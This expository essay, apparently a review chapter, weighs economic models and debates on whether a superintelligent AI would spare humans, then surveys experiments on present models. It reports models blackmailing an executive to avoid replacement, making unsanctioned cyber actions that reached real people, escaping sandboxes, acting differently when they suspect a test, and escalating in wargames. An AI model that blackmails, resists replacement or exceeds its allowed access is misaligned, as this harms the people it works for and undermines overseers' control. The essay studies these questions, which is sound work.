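Taxing is worth 400 and robbing 190 when δ is 0.9, but taxing is worth only 80 and robbing 110 when δ is 0.5. Taxing is better whenever δ is above two thirds, and the same calculation applies to an AI whose victims can flee to a rival. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because a machine with backups has no natural lifespan. He accepts that even a patient AI might keep people as slaves, and would then give them food, healthcare and schooling only as far as this made them produce more.

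In the worst case, the AI gets only one chance to steal, so it has no future income to protect. People can still refuse to produce more than they need to live on, which would leave too little zinc to be worth stealing. If the AI wanted more, it would have to pay in advance. Suppose the zinc would be worth 50 to the AI on delivery, and the AI could earn 30 by ignoring people and doing something else. It should pay in advance if it values zinc delivered later at 60% or more of zinc delivered now. Thompson borrows this idea from a study of bandits in precolonial west central Africa. The tactic would fail against an AI that could force people to work, or that wanted the land under their mines.

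Thompson concludes that the AI would take everything only if three things were true at once:

1. People can't credibly punish it.
2. They can't escape to a rival.
3. It cares little about the future.

An AI with only short-term goals, like Gallow's milk deliverer, may have no reason to conquer the world, but if it already rules the world, it has no reason to leave people anything for the future. Thompson therefore warns that giving AI short-term goals to make it safe could backfire.

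The argument is weak because it assumes the AI can't get zinc without people. Suppose the AI could spend a year replacing the miners with robots, which would bring it nothing that year and 80 in every later year. When δ is 0.9, this plan is worth 720, compared with 400 from taxing. With this option available, the AI would rob people if it were impatient and replace them if it were patient, but no level of patience would lead it to tax them.

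Thompson argues from comparative advantage that the AI would have better uses for its computing power than mining, such as designing nanomachines, so it would leave the mining to people. The argument holds only while people produce more than the AI could get from the land and energy that keep them alive. Thompson also suggests that people could pay a self-sufficient AI to stop polluting, but it is hard to see what they could pay with if the AI needed nothing from them.

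### What happens as the AI needs people less

Mohseni's model covers an AI that gradually stops needing people. The AI and humans share one unit of resources, and a share *x* gives humans a welfare of

1 − e<sup>−*sx*</sup>

where *s* is how productive the resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans had all the resources and *s* was 1, so their welfare was 0.63. If AI makes resources five times as productive, humans need only a fifth of them to reach 0.63 again.

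The AI's capability is how much it achieves towards its own goal per unit of resources. It is fully productive only if humans get enough resources to keep their labour, institutions and infrastructure going. Otherwise it keeps only a fraction of its productivity, and this fraction is called its independence.

Suppose the AI's independence is 0.7, meaning that if it took everything, it would achieve 70% of what all the resources could yield at full productivity. If it left humans a fifth of the resources and they kept working, it would achieve 80%, so it gains by leaving them as well off as they were before AI. At an independence of 0.85, it would achieve more by taking everything. The threshold is 0.8, as long as humans need less than a fifth of the resources to keep working. The AI's capability doesn't affect this threshold, because it multiplies both results equally.

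Below 0.8, humans might still get a good deal, but it isn't certain. If humans could keep working with only a twentieth of the resources, and would have even less if relations broke down, an AI with enough bargaining power would give them just that twentieth, leaving their welfare at about 35% of what it was before AI.

Once an AI is fully independent of humans, they have nothing to sell it. They could still get their fifth of an uncaring AI's output if they could threaten to destroy more than that. But the threat would weaken as the AI grew more capable, because the same damage would be a smaller share of its output.

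Otherwise, the AI would have to care about humans. Mohseni gives human welfare a weight between 0 and 1 in the AI's decisions, and the AI's own goal gets the rest. The paper calls the weight on human welfare "alignment", which is narrower than the usual meaning. At a capability of 10, leaving humans a fifth of the resources reduces the AI's output by 2 units and gives humans 0.63 units of welfare, so the AI gains from this only if the weight on human welfare is above 0.76. At a capability of 100, leaving them the same fifth reduces its output by 20 units, and the weight must be above 0.97.

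These are minimum weights. An AI that could dictate the terms would need weights of about 0.84 and 0.98, because it would stop giving as soon as it valued the next bit of resources more than the human welfare those resources would produce. The exact figures depend on the units for output and welfare, so 0.97 isn't a target for engineers. The important result is that the weight rises towards 1 as capability grows, if nothing else changes.

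Some people would keep their leverage longer than others. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of humanity controls something the AI depends on, such as computer chips. This group stays better off than before AI until the AI's independence reaches about 0.92, even if the AI gives their welfare no weight. Everyone else has less bargaining power and more to lose from a conflict. To be better off than before AI, they need the AI to give human welfare a weight of 0.81 when its independence is 0.5. Average welfare could therefore rise even if most people became worse off.

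### How far the two models disagree

Thompson asks whether an AI would take everything, while Mohseni asks whether people would end up worse off than before AI. A patient AI that taxed people heavily might leave them with something and still make them worse off than they were before.

Thompson and Mohseni also differ about competition. In Thompson's model, people benefit when AIs compete for what people produce. Mohseni agrees that competition can raise people's share, but only up to the value of their cooperation, which is zero once AIs no longer need them. Competition could even eliminate the AIs that care about people. Suppose some AIs leave 20% of their resources to people while others leave nothing, and each kind multiplies in proportion to what it keeps. If monitors catch a selfish AI half the time and take 30% of its resources, it loses 15% on average. That is less than the generous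 AIs give away, so the selfish ones spread.

The deepest disagreement is about whether an AI will always want what people produce. Thompson assumes it will. Mohseni assumes an AI will need people less as it becomes more capable, but allows that this need might never shrink if new jobs for humans keep appearing. Mohseni's assumption seems more realistic for a superintelligence, though to do without people it would also need robots that could build and repair everything it runs on. Until it had them, Thompson's reasons for restraint could still protect people.

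Law might protect people after their work has lost its value. The economist Robin Hanson argues that humans could live on income from what they own if all parties accepted the same law. A family with shares in a robot factory wouldn't need jobs. But Mohseni points out that somebody has to enforce the law. If the enforcer is another AI, people depend on how much that AI cares about them. If the AI obeys because of a built-in constraint, its designers have already solved part of the alignment problem.

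### Would slight kindness be enough?

Mohseni's high weights come partly from the assumption that humans need a fifth of all resources. A civilization spread across many stars could keep everyone on Earth comfortable with a far smaller share. If humans could use resources a trillion times as productively as before AI, they would need only a trillionth of them. An AI with a capability of 100 might then give them that share even if it cared billions of times as much about its own goal as about people.

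Nate Soares and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano debated this possibility in the comments on Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). Soares argues that a completely indifferent AI would kill everyone because it could burn plants and animals for energy, it could use the sunlight that keeps Earth warm, and it would want to stop people from building a rival superintelligence. He thinks cows survive partly because humans can't yet rearrange their atoms into anything more useful. Some horses survived the arrival of tractors because people like horses, but humans would survive for that reason only if the AI liked them.

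Christiano replied that Soares should put numbers on what the AI would gain. He guessed that killing everyone would bring it between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, and that keeping Earth livable while it built its industry might delay it by about a month. With so little at stake, even a tiny preference about humans would decide what the AI did with them. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on preserving the environment and respecting gods they don't believe in. Christiano saw no good reason to be confident that an AI would have no such preference, particularly about the civilization that created it.

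An AI might also treat people well in case it was in a simulation run by someone who wanted to see how it treated them once it believed it had won. If it saw a one-in-a-million chance of losing everything for failing such a test, giving people a billionth of its resources would be worthwhile. But the argument works only if the AI thinks a tester is more likely to reward kindness to humans than some different behaviour. Soares said a related argument for cooperating with distant civilizations had always looked like "mumbojumbo" to him.

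Soares answered that the essay was only about an AI with no concern for people. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans, but such an AI might replace us with an improved version. People who love dogs have bred pugs that struggle to breathe, and an AI that was fond of humans could harm us in a similar way. Christiano's argument is a good reason to doubt that extinction would be almost certain after a takeover. It is a much weaker reason to expect a good life, because an AI could care slightly whether people exist without caring what they want.

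Even Christiano thought an AI takeover had about a 50% chance of involving billions of deaths. He thought the most likely cause was conflict between powerful AIs. A few days' delay hardly matters to a civilization with no rivals, but an AI that falls a few days behind in a war might lose most of what it could have had. A fairly weak AI might also kill people to win control. Soares thought a single AI could gain a decisive lead more easily than Christiano believed, so he expected any struggle between AIs to be short.

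Another commenter first estimated a 50% chance that a misaligned AI takeover would kill more than 99% of people, then lowered the estimate to perhaps 20%. These are guesses by people who have thought about the subject, and there are no past takeovers to check them against.

### Why not just go to space?

An AI might avoid fighting humans by leaving Earth. Kornetzke (2026), in *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence*, asks why it would fight more than eight billion people over one planet when nearly everything else within reach is empty. He also compares life on Earth to the only copy of a library that took four billion years to write, which an AI that valued knowledge would want to keep. Like Musk's argument about curiosity, this applies only to an AI that prefers life on Earth to whatever it could build in its place.

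An AI could use both Earth and space, though the first point treats them as alternatives. It would begin on Earth, so it could reach Earth's metals and energy first. Even after it left, it would have a reason to stay nearby. *On eating the Sun* (2025) points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years of Earth.

An AI that wanted all the Sun's energy could surround it with solar collectors, called a Dyson sphere. Earth would freeze unless the AI left a gap for sunlight to reach it. The AI would lose less than half a billionth of the Sun's output through the gap, but Yudkowsky argues that a small loss isn't a reason to accept it. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion fortune, which Arnault would refuse even though he could easily afford it.

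This argument answers anyone who thinks the size of space makes people safe from an indifferent AI, but it doesn't answer Christiano, whose AI isn't quite indifferent. Rich people do give money away, though usually to causes they have chosen rather than to any stranger who asks. Whether the AI would leave the gap depends on whether humanity is one of the causes it cares about.

### Would it bother to harm people it didn't need?

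An AI that needs nothing from people might have little reason to harm them. Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, argues that as people lose control of the world, harming them becomes easier for AIs but also less useful. He compares humans in such a world to today's hunter-gatherers, whom you might want to oppose if they ran the world's major governments. They don't, so they almost never get in your way.

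Barnett knows that people also destroy wild animals' homes without seeing the animals as a threat. He thinks humans would do better because they can negotiate agreements and might upgrade their own minds to keep up. AIs might also protect weaker minds because stronger AIs could one day overtake them, much as people protect the old because they expect to grow old themselves. But AIs could protect outdated AIs for that reason without protecting us.

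Being able to negotiate may not help people much either. One of Barnett's critics imagined AIs that cared nothing about people and agreed among themselves to take everything people owned. The AIs could offer people a painless death in return for not resisting. Both sides might prefer this to war, so it would fall within the bargaining range.

Barnett's comparison is right about self-defence, but farmers took most of the land hunter-gatherers lived on because they wanted to farm it. Mohseni accepts that people would be no worse off if the AI could get everything it wanted without taking what they have. If it wanted their land or energy, it could avoid a war by buying so much that they couldn't afford what was left.

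### How much is enough?

Much of this disagreement depends on whether the AI's goals are insatiable. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* that an AI probably couldn't be satisfied as easily as a person who needs oxygen. A diver who runs out of air will fight to reach the surface, but won't keep gathering oxygen once there. An AI that had a hundred goals and could fully satisfy 99 of them would still want the rest of the universe for the last one. Even an AI with a single modest goal might never be satisfied, like Bostrom's AI that kept recounting its 32 paperclips.

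Mohseni's result requires a stronger kind of insatiability than simply wanting more. As the AI becomes more capable, the value of extra resources to it must grow without limit relative to their value to people who have just enough to match their old welfare.

An AI could get 99 points of value from running one laboratory and at most one more point from everything else in the universe. It would always want more, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, but a trillionth of the universe's resources would be worth only about a trillionth of a point to it, so very slight kindness would be enough to stop it from taking Earth. An AI that valued every paperclip equally might be able to make billions of paperclips from the same trillionth, and its concern for people would have to outweigh the value of them all.

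Mohseni tested how much this matters by running the model with thousands of combinations of settings. When the AI was highly independent, had strong bargaining power and could do people great harm, the median weight it needed to put on human welfare was 0.98 if the value of its goal grew with its capability, and 0.51 if it didn't. The required weight also stays well below 1 if resources become more useful to people as quickly as they do to the AI. But people need some land, food and energy, and technology can reduce those needs only so far.

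An AI with satiable goals would lose little by sparing people, but it would still need some reason to spare them, and it could be dangerous if it didn't care about them at all. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that it might need a whole solar system before it was satisfied, or might strip Earth for materials on its way to getting one.

Developers could give an AI a reason to treat humans well early on, while they still have something to offer it. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) argues that some unintended desires are easy to satisfy, and that refusing them needlessly turns a cooperative AI into an opponent. For example, an AI that badly wants high scores might do careless safety research to get them. If its developers gave it the scores, it might concentrate on doing the research well. The proposal is mainly for AIs that largely want to help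 and can't yet overpower their developers. It would do little to restrain an AI that could give itself the scores.

An AI can also give people material comfort more easily than control over it. Mohseni shows that if people value being able to correct the AI, it needs to care about them even when its goals can be fully satisfied. An AI that wanted only one laboratory could easily give everyone on Earth a house and a doctor, but if it let them rewrite its goals, they might close the laboratory.

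## What do present AI systems do when goals conflict?

Nobody can test a superintelligence yet, but researchers can give today's AI systems goals that conflict with what people want and observe what they do. Most of the evidence comes from language models working as agents, which can send emails, run programs or command a simulated army as well as answer questions.

### Harmless goals and blackmail

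In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in fictional companies. Each model had a harmless business goal and could read and send company emails without approval. In one scenario, the company was changing direction, and an executive planned to replace the model with one that had a different goal. The emails also revealed that the executive was having an affair.

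Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs. GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Some models acted against the company because of a goal conflict, even when nobody planned to replace them. Others did so to avoid replacement when there was no goal conflict. When the team removed both the goal conflict and the threat of replacement, the misbehaviour almost disappeared.

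The models behaved much like Omohundro's chess robot, whose harmless goal gives it a reason to stay switched on. But the team had designed the scenario so that blackmail was nearly the only way to avoid replacement, and had put a useful secret among a handful of emails. In novels, a secret revealed early usually matters later, so a model that learned from novels might have been finishing the story. The 96% figure therefore doesn't estimate how often an office assistant would turn to blackmail. Lynch and colleagues knew of no such case outside a test.

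The researchers also asked Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was being tested. If the model had only been role-playing, we might expect it to blackmail more often when it thought it was in a test.

### When tests reached real people

In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 the task of retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute deliberately gave the model internet access and ran it without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

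The institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models, two of them involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that they included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project.

Part of the objection to the blackmail study doesn't apply to these incidents, because they happened during an ordinary exercise that didn't depend on a threat to replace the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor security and two faults in the models' behaviour: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Neither fault involves hatred of people or a wish to rule them.

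Four other incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, are harder to interpret. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. A model that believed what it was told may have been careless rather than malicious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts that found no other case as serious. Most of those transcripts gave the model little chance to do anything similar, so four in 481 million isn't a useful estimate of the risk.

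### Do models have consistent preferences?

An AI that wanted one thing on Monday and the opposite on Tuesday would be a poor conqueror. The arguments for conflict assume an agent with fairly stable goals, and Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for signs of them. They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, and gave each outcome a value μ and a spread σ that best explained the answers. The model should then choose A over B with probability

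P(A over B) = Φ((μ<sub>A</sub> − μ<sub>B</sub>) / √(σ<sub>A</sub>² + σ<sub>B</sub>²))

Φ is the running total of the standard bell curve, and it converts the gap between the two values into the probability that the model prefers A to B. That probability is 50% if the values are equal and 84% if A's value is higher by an amount equal to the denominator. The formula fits badly if a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

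Larger models had more consistent preferences than smaller ones, and the largest almost never preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. More capable models were also more opposed to changes in their values. Both results support the view that smarter AIs will have firmer goals and try to keep them. Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's answers implied that it valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American ones.

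Forcing a model to choose can make its preferences look stronger than they are. If you repeatedly had to say which of two strangers of different nationalities should live, someone could use your answers to calculate an "exchange rate" between nationalities, even if you thought all lives were equal. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, showed that small changes in the form of the questions can greatly change the values a model appears to have. A model might also report the same preference consistently but never act on it.

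Firm preferences needn't be permanent either. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a small model to answer more as a simulated assembly of citizens would. The small model had no way to resist this retraining, but a superintelligence might.

### Simulated wars

Wargames test whether models make deals or fight. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games, with each model playing six against each of the others and one against itself. Each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each side also announced what it would do, and could lie.

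In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons. The table shows how often each model reached each of three levels of escalation.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened all-out nuclear attack or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

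GPT-5.2's two all-out wars were accidents. The game sometimes replaced a player's move with a more violent one, and in both cases GPT-5.2 had already chosen an extreme move. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

The games fit Fearon's account of preventive war. In every game about a rising and a declining power, models reasoned that they should act before the balance shifted. Threats rarely calmed opponents, who de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level moves. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing, which makes a bargaining range of little use.

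The models in these games had reasons to be stubborn that an AI in a real conflict might not have. Payne cast them as national leaders, some inclined to take risks, and told a player in at least one scenario that its opportunity might not come again. Every game also ended with a winner, so a refusal to concede may show only that a model was playing to win, as a chess player would. The models had nothing of their own to lose, so their choices are better evidence of how they would advise or imitate a leader than of how they would defend their own interests.

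Small changes in the situation made a large difference. GPT-5.2 was so restrained in games without a deadline that it lost all four it played against other models. It won six of eight games with a deadline, and the median of its highest escalation in each game rose from nuclear posturing to the brink of all-out war. Payne can't say how much of this was due to the deadline, because the scenarios with deadlines differed in other ways too. But anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have underestimated how far it would escalate.

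Two copies of the same model don't necessarily make peace. When Claude played a war game against itself, the game turned nuclear by the fourth turn and was over by the seventh. GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear posturing, even though one side was slowly losing territory.

The same companies' models also differed in the prisoner's dilemma, the game Salib and Goldstein use to describe humans and AIs. In 2025, Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros studied nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated versions of the game. Google's models exploited opponents who cooperated, OpenAI's kept cooperating even when this was disastrous for them, and Anthropic's adapted to their opponents. All the models faced the same payoffs, so the payoffs alone can't explain the differences.

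### Two copies with nothing to fight over

Models can behave very differently when they have no contest to win. For the system card of Claude Opus 4, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, Anthropic (2025) let pairs of copies talk freely for 30 turns. In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. Most later moved on to gratitude and cosmic unity, and some ended in Sanskrit, emoji or silence. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way.

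The copies of the model had no task, no scarce resources and no reason to disagree, so their conversations couldn't show how they would handle a conflict. In another test, the same model blackmailed an executive in 96% of runs.

Scott Alexander suggests a simpler explanation in *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025). Each copy responds to the other's last message, so a slight tendency in Claude's character could grow with every reply. If each message were 5% more mystical than the one before, the thirtieth would be about four times as mystical as the first. In the same way, two copies of a slightly quarrelsome model might become much more hostile.

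### Do more capable models behave better?

Several measures of misbehaviour have fallen sharply as models became more capable. *Overview*, a guide to the system card of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports a 0.8% rate of destructive actions in tests of the model in April 2026, down from 25% two generations earlier. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra on more than 54,000 of its own programming tasks and found about half as many signs of more serious misbehaviour as with GPT-5.6 Sol.

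Anthropic's newest results, from November 2026, show a still larger drop. In a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed environment that a model is supposed to stay inside), Claude Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

Progress has not been steady, though. In its tests, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 behaved about as well as Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 was also the model whose actions affected real people in the UK institute's exercise.

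Greater capability therefore doesn't seem to make models behave better or worse by itself. Mythos 5.2 is more capable than Mythos 5 and behaved much better in the sandbox, but Mythos 5 showed no such improvement over Opus 4.8. Training is the most likely explanation. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra's improvement to changes throughout training, including the text the model first learned from and how OpenAI graded its later work. But developers change many things between versions, and nobody outside the companies can test each change separately.

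Developers evidently have to work to make models behave well, so good behaviour seems not to come automatically with intelligence. That work has often succeeded, which counts against the view that capable models must turn against people.

A model that behaves better on each task can still be more dangerous overall. If its rate of destructive actions falls from 25% to 0.8% but people give it a hundred times as many tasks, it will take about three times as many destructive actions. A more capable model can also do more damage with each destructive action. *Section 4a*, another part of the guide to the Mythos Preview system card, quotes Anthropic as calling that model its best-aligned so far and also probably its greatest alignment risk.

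After the incidents in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It kept that rating for Mythos 5.2, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews each new system card, tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### Models that suspect a test

Good test results mean less if a model behaved well because it thought it was being tested. In its audits of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic looked for this with tools that read the model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts, the tools linked awareness of a test to something the model chose to do, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*).

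Cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how this awareness changes the model's behavior. The answer could matter a lot. Suppose a model misbehaves in 3% of tests, but never when it suspects it is being tested. If it is suspicious in 43% of tests, it misbehaves in about 5% of the rest. If it is suspicious in 90%, that figure rises to 30%.

A model can suspect that it is being tested and still act exactly as it would have otherwise, as an honest cashier does when the customer might be an inspector. Suspicion can also make behaviour worse, because a model that thinks nothing is real may see no harm in breaking things. The four incidents in which Claude models were told they were in a simulation could be examples of this.

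More realistic tests would help, but a more capable model will probably be better at spotting the remaining differences between tests and real use. Watching models in ordinary use avoids some of this problem, but it can't show what a model would do with a rare chance to seize power, because ordinary users don't offer one.

### Good behaviour without power

Present models lack the power and independence that the arguments about superintelligence assume. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, thinks it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, let alone run the mines, factories and power stations that its computers depend on. In Mohseni's terms, Mythos 5.2's independence is close to zero, so even a completely selfish version would have good reason to cooperate with people.

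We learn more from a model's bad behaviour than from its good behaviour. If a model harms strangers to finish an exercise, it doesn't put their welfare first, at least in that situation. But one that behaves well might care about people, or might have nothing to gain from harming them yet.

Suppose you think a model is equally likely to be trustworthy or to be waiting for a better opportunity. Suppose also that a trustworthy model would pass a set of tests 99% of the time, and a waiting one 90%. Passing the tests then raises the chance that the model is trustworthy only from 50% to about 52%.

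Few people would start from a 50% chance that today's models are misaligned. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe, pervasive misalignment in them is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, partly because Anthropic has experience with earlier models and with models it deliberately trained to be misaligned. The report also warns that models' capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow. If that happened, weaker models' long record of good behaviour would be a poor guide to how the first model able to do without humans would behave.

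## Would its mind be alien or human-like?

People who call a superintelligence's mind alien may mean that it would have strange goals, think in strange ways, or have thoughts humans couldn't follow. None of these implies the others. An AI that wanted only to make paperclips but explained its plans in clear English would have an alien goal and readable thoughts. AlphaZero has the same goal as a human chess player but finds its moves very differently. A person who keeps a diary in an unbreakable cipher has an ordinary human mind, but nobody else can read the diary.

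### The space of possible minds

In 1984 the philosopher Aaron Sloman proposed that people explore the "space of possible minds" rather than argue about which things have minds. This space includes animals, machines and beings nobody has met, which may be similar in some ways and very different in others.

Yudkowsky later used the idea to warn against predicting an AI's behaviour from human behaviour. On his map of the space, all humans fit inside a tiny dot because our brains have nearly the same design, while two AIs might be less alike than a person and a petunia. If specifying a mind takes up to a trillion bits, there are about 2<sup>1,000,000,000,000</sup> possible minds, and any claim about all of them has that many chances to be false.

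Bostrom argued in 2012 that an AI could be less human-like than a biological extraterrestrial. The extraterrestrial would have evolved, so it would probably care about things like food and injury, but an AI needn't care about them.

The space of possible minds is so large that we shouldn't claim every possible AI would be kind, or that every one would be cruel. But its size, like the number of possible goals, is little help in predicting which AIs people will actually build. Nearly all the ways to fill a page with letters produce gibberish, yet a page from a library book is almost certainly readable. Similarly, the AIs we get will depend on which part of the space developers' training methods reach.

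### Characters learned from human text

Language models start by learning to predict human writing. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. To continue the story well, a model has to track what each of them knows and wants. By predicting billions of such passages, it learns to simulate many characters, or personas.

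In a later stage called post-training, developers reward the model for helpful and honest answers. According to Marks and colleagues, this mostly selects and refines one character, the Assistant, from those the model can already play. Users of Claude or ChatGPT are talking to that character.

This explains some odd behaviour. When someone asked Claude why humans crave sugar, it referred to "our ancestors" and "our biology". Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Researchers also wrote the start of a private thought for Claude Opus 4 about hiding its secret goal, and the model finished it with "making paperclips". Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training gave Claude this goal. It probably came from stories about dangerous AIs.

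Marks and colleagues also describe evidence from inside the models. Lu and others found a pattern of activity associated with being the Assistant that existed before post-training, when it seemed to represent helpful, professional humans. Shone and Dunlap (2026) likewise found that later training reuses functions a model's neurons already had (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*).

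Marks and colleagues compare this to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones for different uses in different animals. The comparison also shows the limits of the evidence, since bats can fly and people can't, even though a bat's wing has much the same bones as a human arm.

### Do different networks learn the same picture of the world?

If very different AIs keep learning the same picture of the world, human brains may have learned something close to it too. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that neural networks' internal representations converge on a shared model of reality as the networks become more capable. A representation is the list of numbers a network produces for something like a photo or a sentence. Researchers can compare two networks by checking whether they produce similar lists for the same photos or sentences.

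Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some of the apparent agreement between networks comes from their size. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two networks with 24 layers each have 576 such pairs. If each pair had a 5% chance of looking similar by luck, about 29 pairs would.

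To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that they no longer matched between networks, measured how much similarity remained by chance, and counted only similarity above that level. Most of the overall convergence disappeared. But networks trained on images and networks trained on text still tended to place the same items close together. For example, two networks might both place wolves next to dogs, but at different distances.

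Researchers still disagree about how far the convergence goes. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports agreement beyond close neighbours even after such a correction, though the agreement weakens under stricter measures. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that correlations can't show what a representation is about. For example, a pattern that appears whenever a network is shown a horse might stand for horses, or for both horses and cows that look like horses in the dark.

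Networks with similar representations can also reason differently. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that signals about whether an answer was correct carried over from one model to another, where they could be read with 66% accuracy. But removing those signals changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of the models' predictions, so the models contained the information but made little use of it.

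Networks can also agree with each other without agreeing with people. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) notes that Huh and colleagues discussed similarity to brains only briefly. Networks may agree because they all learn from photos people took and text people wrote. Even if an AI and people shared exactly the same picture of the world, they could have different goals, just as a poacher and a ranger can use the same map of a forest for different purposes.

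### The actor and the mask

Yudkowsky and Soares think that a model's human-like conversation reveals little about the mind producing it. They argue that, just as a sober actor can play a drunk, a model that can imitate millions of people needn't think like any of them. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith summarises their view as the claim that training produces a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high rewards.

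People often illustrate this view with a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask. The Assistant is the mask, and the monster could take it off once it had enough power. Marks and colleagues contrast this with the view that a language model is more like an operating system that runs a simulation. The Assistant is a person in the simulation, and the system, like the laws of physics, has no goals of its own. If that is right, an AI is safe as long as the Assistant has safe intentions.

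Its mind could be somewhere between alien and human-like. Suppose a company trains an AI to keep users talking. The AI might learn to switch to whichever character best holds each user's attention, perhaps a flirt for one person and a conspiracy theorist for another. The whole system would then pursue a goal that none of its characters had.

Some evidence counts against the shoggoth view, in which a hidden agent with its own plans is always in control. When researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a computer file and wrote the rest of the file. If there were such an agent, we might expect to see some sign of it there.

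Another experiment is harder to explain if only the Assistant has preferences. Researchers wrote a message in which a user told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that a coin flip would decide its task. It would solve a dice problem if the coin landed heads, or write a program for poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. The message stopped just before the result, and Claude continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Before post-training, the same model usually gave the two results about equal chances in many versions of this test. The Assistant's preferences had affected what the model wrote in the user's message. But most people would also prefer the dice problem, so those preferences were not alien. Marks and colleagues don't think either result settles whether only the Assistant has preferences.

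Future training could make the human characters less important. AlphaZero learned from its own games, so whatever pursues goals in it isn't a character from human text. A language model trained to run hundreds of factories from sensor readings might also need abilities that no human character has. Marks and colleagues didn't notice their account becoming less accurate in 2025, when companies greatly expanded post-training, but they think it could. Their account is better evidence about today's AIs than about a superintelligence, which would probably need much more post-training.

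### When one bad habit changes the whole character

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to give insecure code in response to simple requests, and the models sometimes began to express desires to harm humans or take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. A human programmer who learned to write insecure code wouldn't normally start expressing such desires.

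Marks and colleagues suggest that training on an answer makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it, which would explain why training can seem to knock off a mask. Suppose a model starts with a 98% chance that the Assistant is honest and a 2% chance that it is malicious. Suppose also that an honest programmer would secretly leave a security hole in 1% of programs, and a malicious one in half of them. After training on one insecure program, the two characters are about equally likely. After a second, the chance that the Assistant is malicious rises to 98%.

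An honest programmer would also have written insecure code if the user had asked for it, so the example would not be evidence about the Assistant's character. When researchers kept the code the same but changed the training requests to ask explicitly for insecure code, the models no longer became broadly misaligned.

Marks and colleagues also report that Wang and others found a "toxic persona" pattern inside GPT-4o that strongly controlled this kind of misbehaviour. The pattern was also active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters. This is good evidence that the bad behaviour came from human examples rather than from a hidden alien mind. But one bad habit at work rarely changes a person's character this much, so even if the model's villainous persona is human-like, the model seems to adopt it more easily than a person would.

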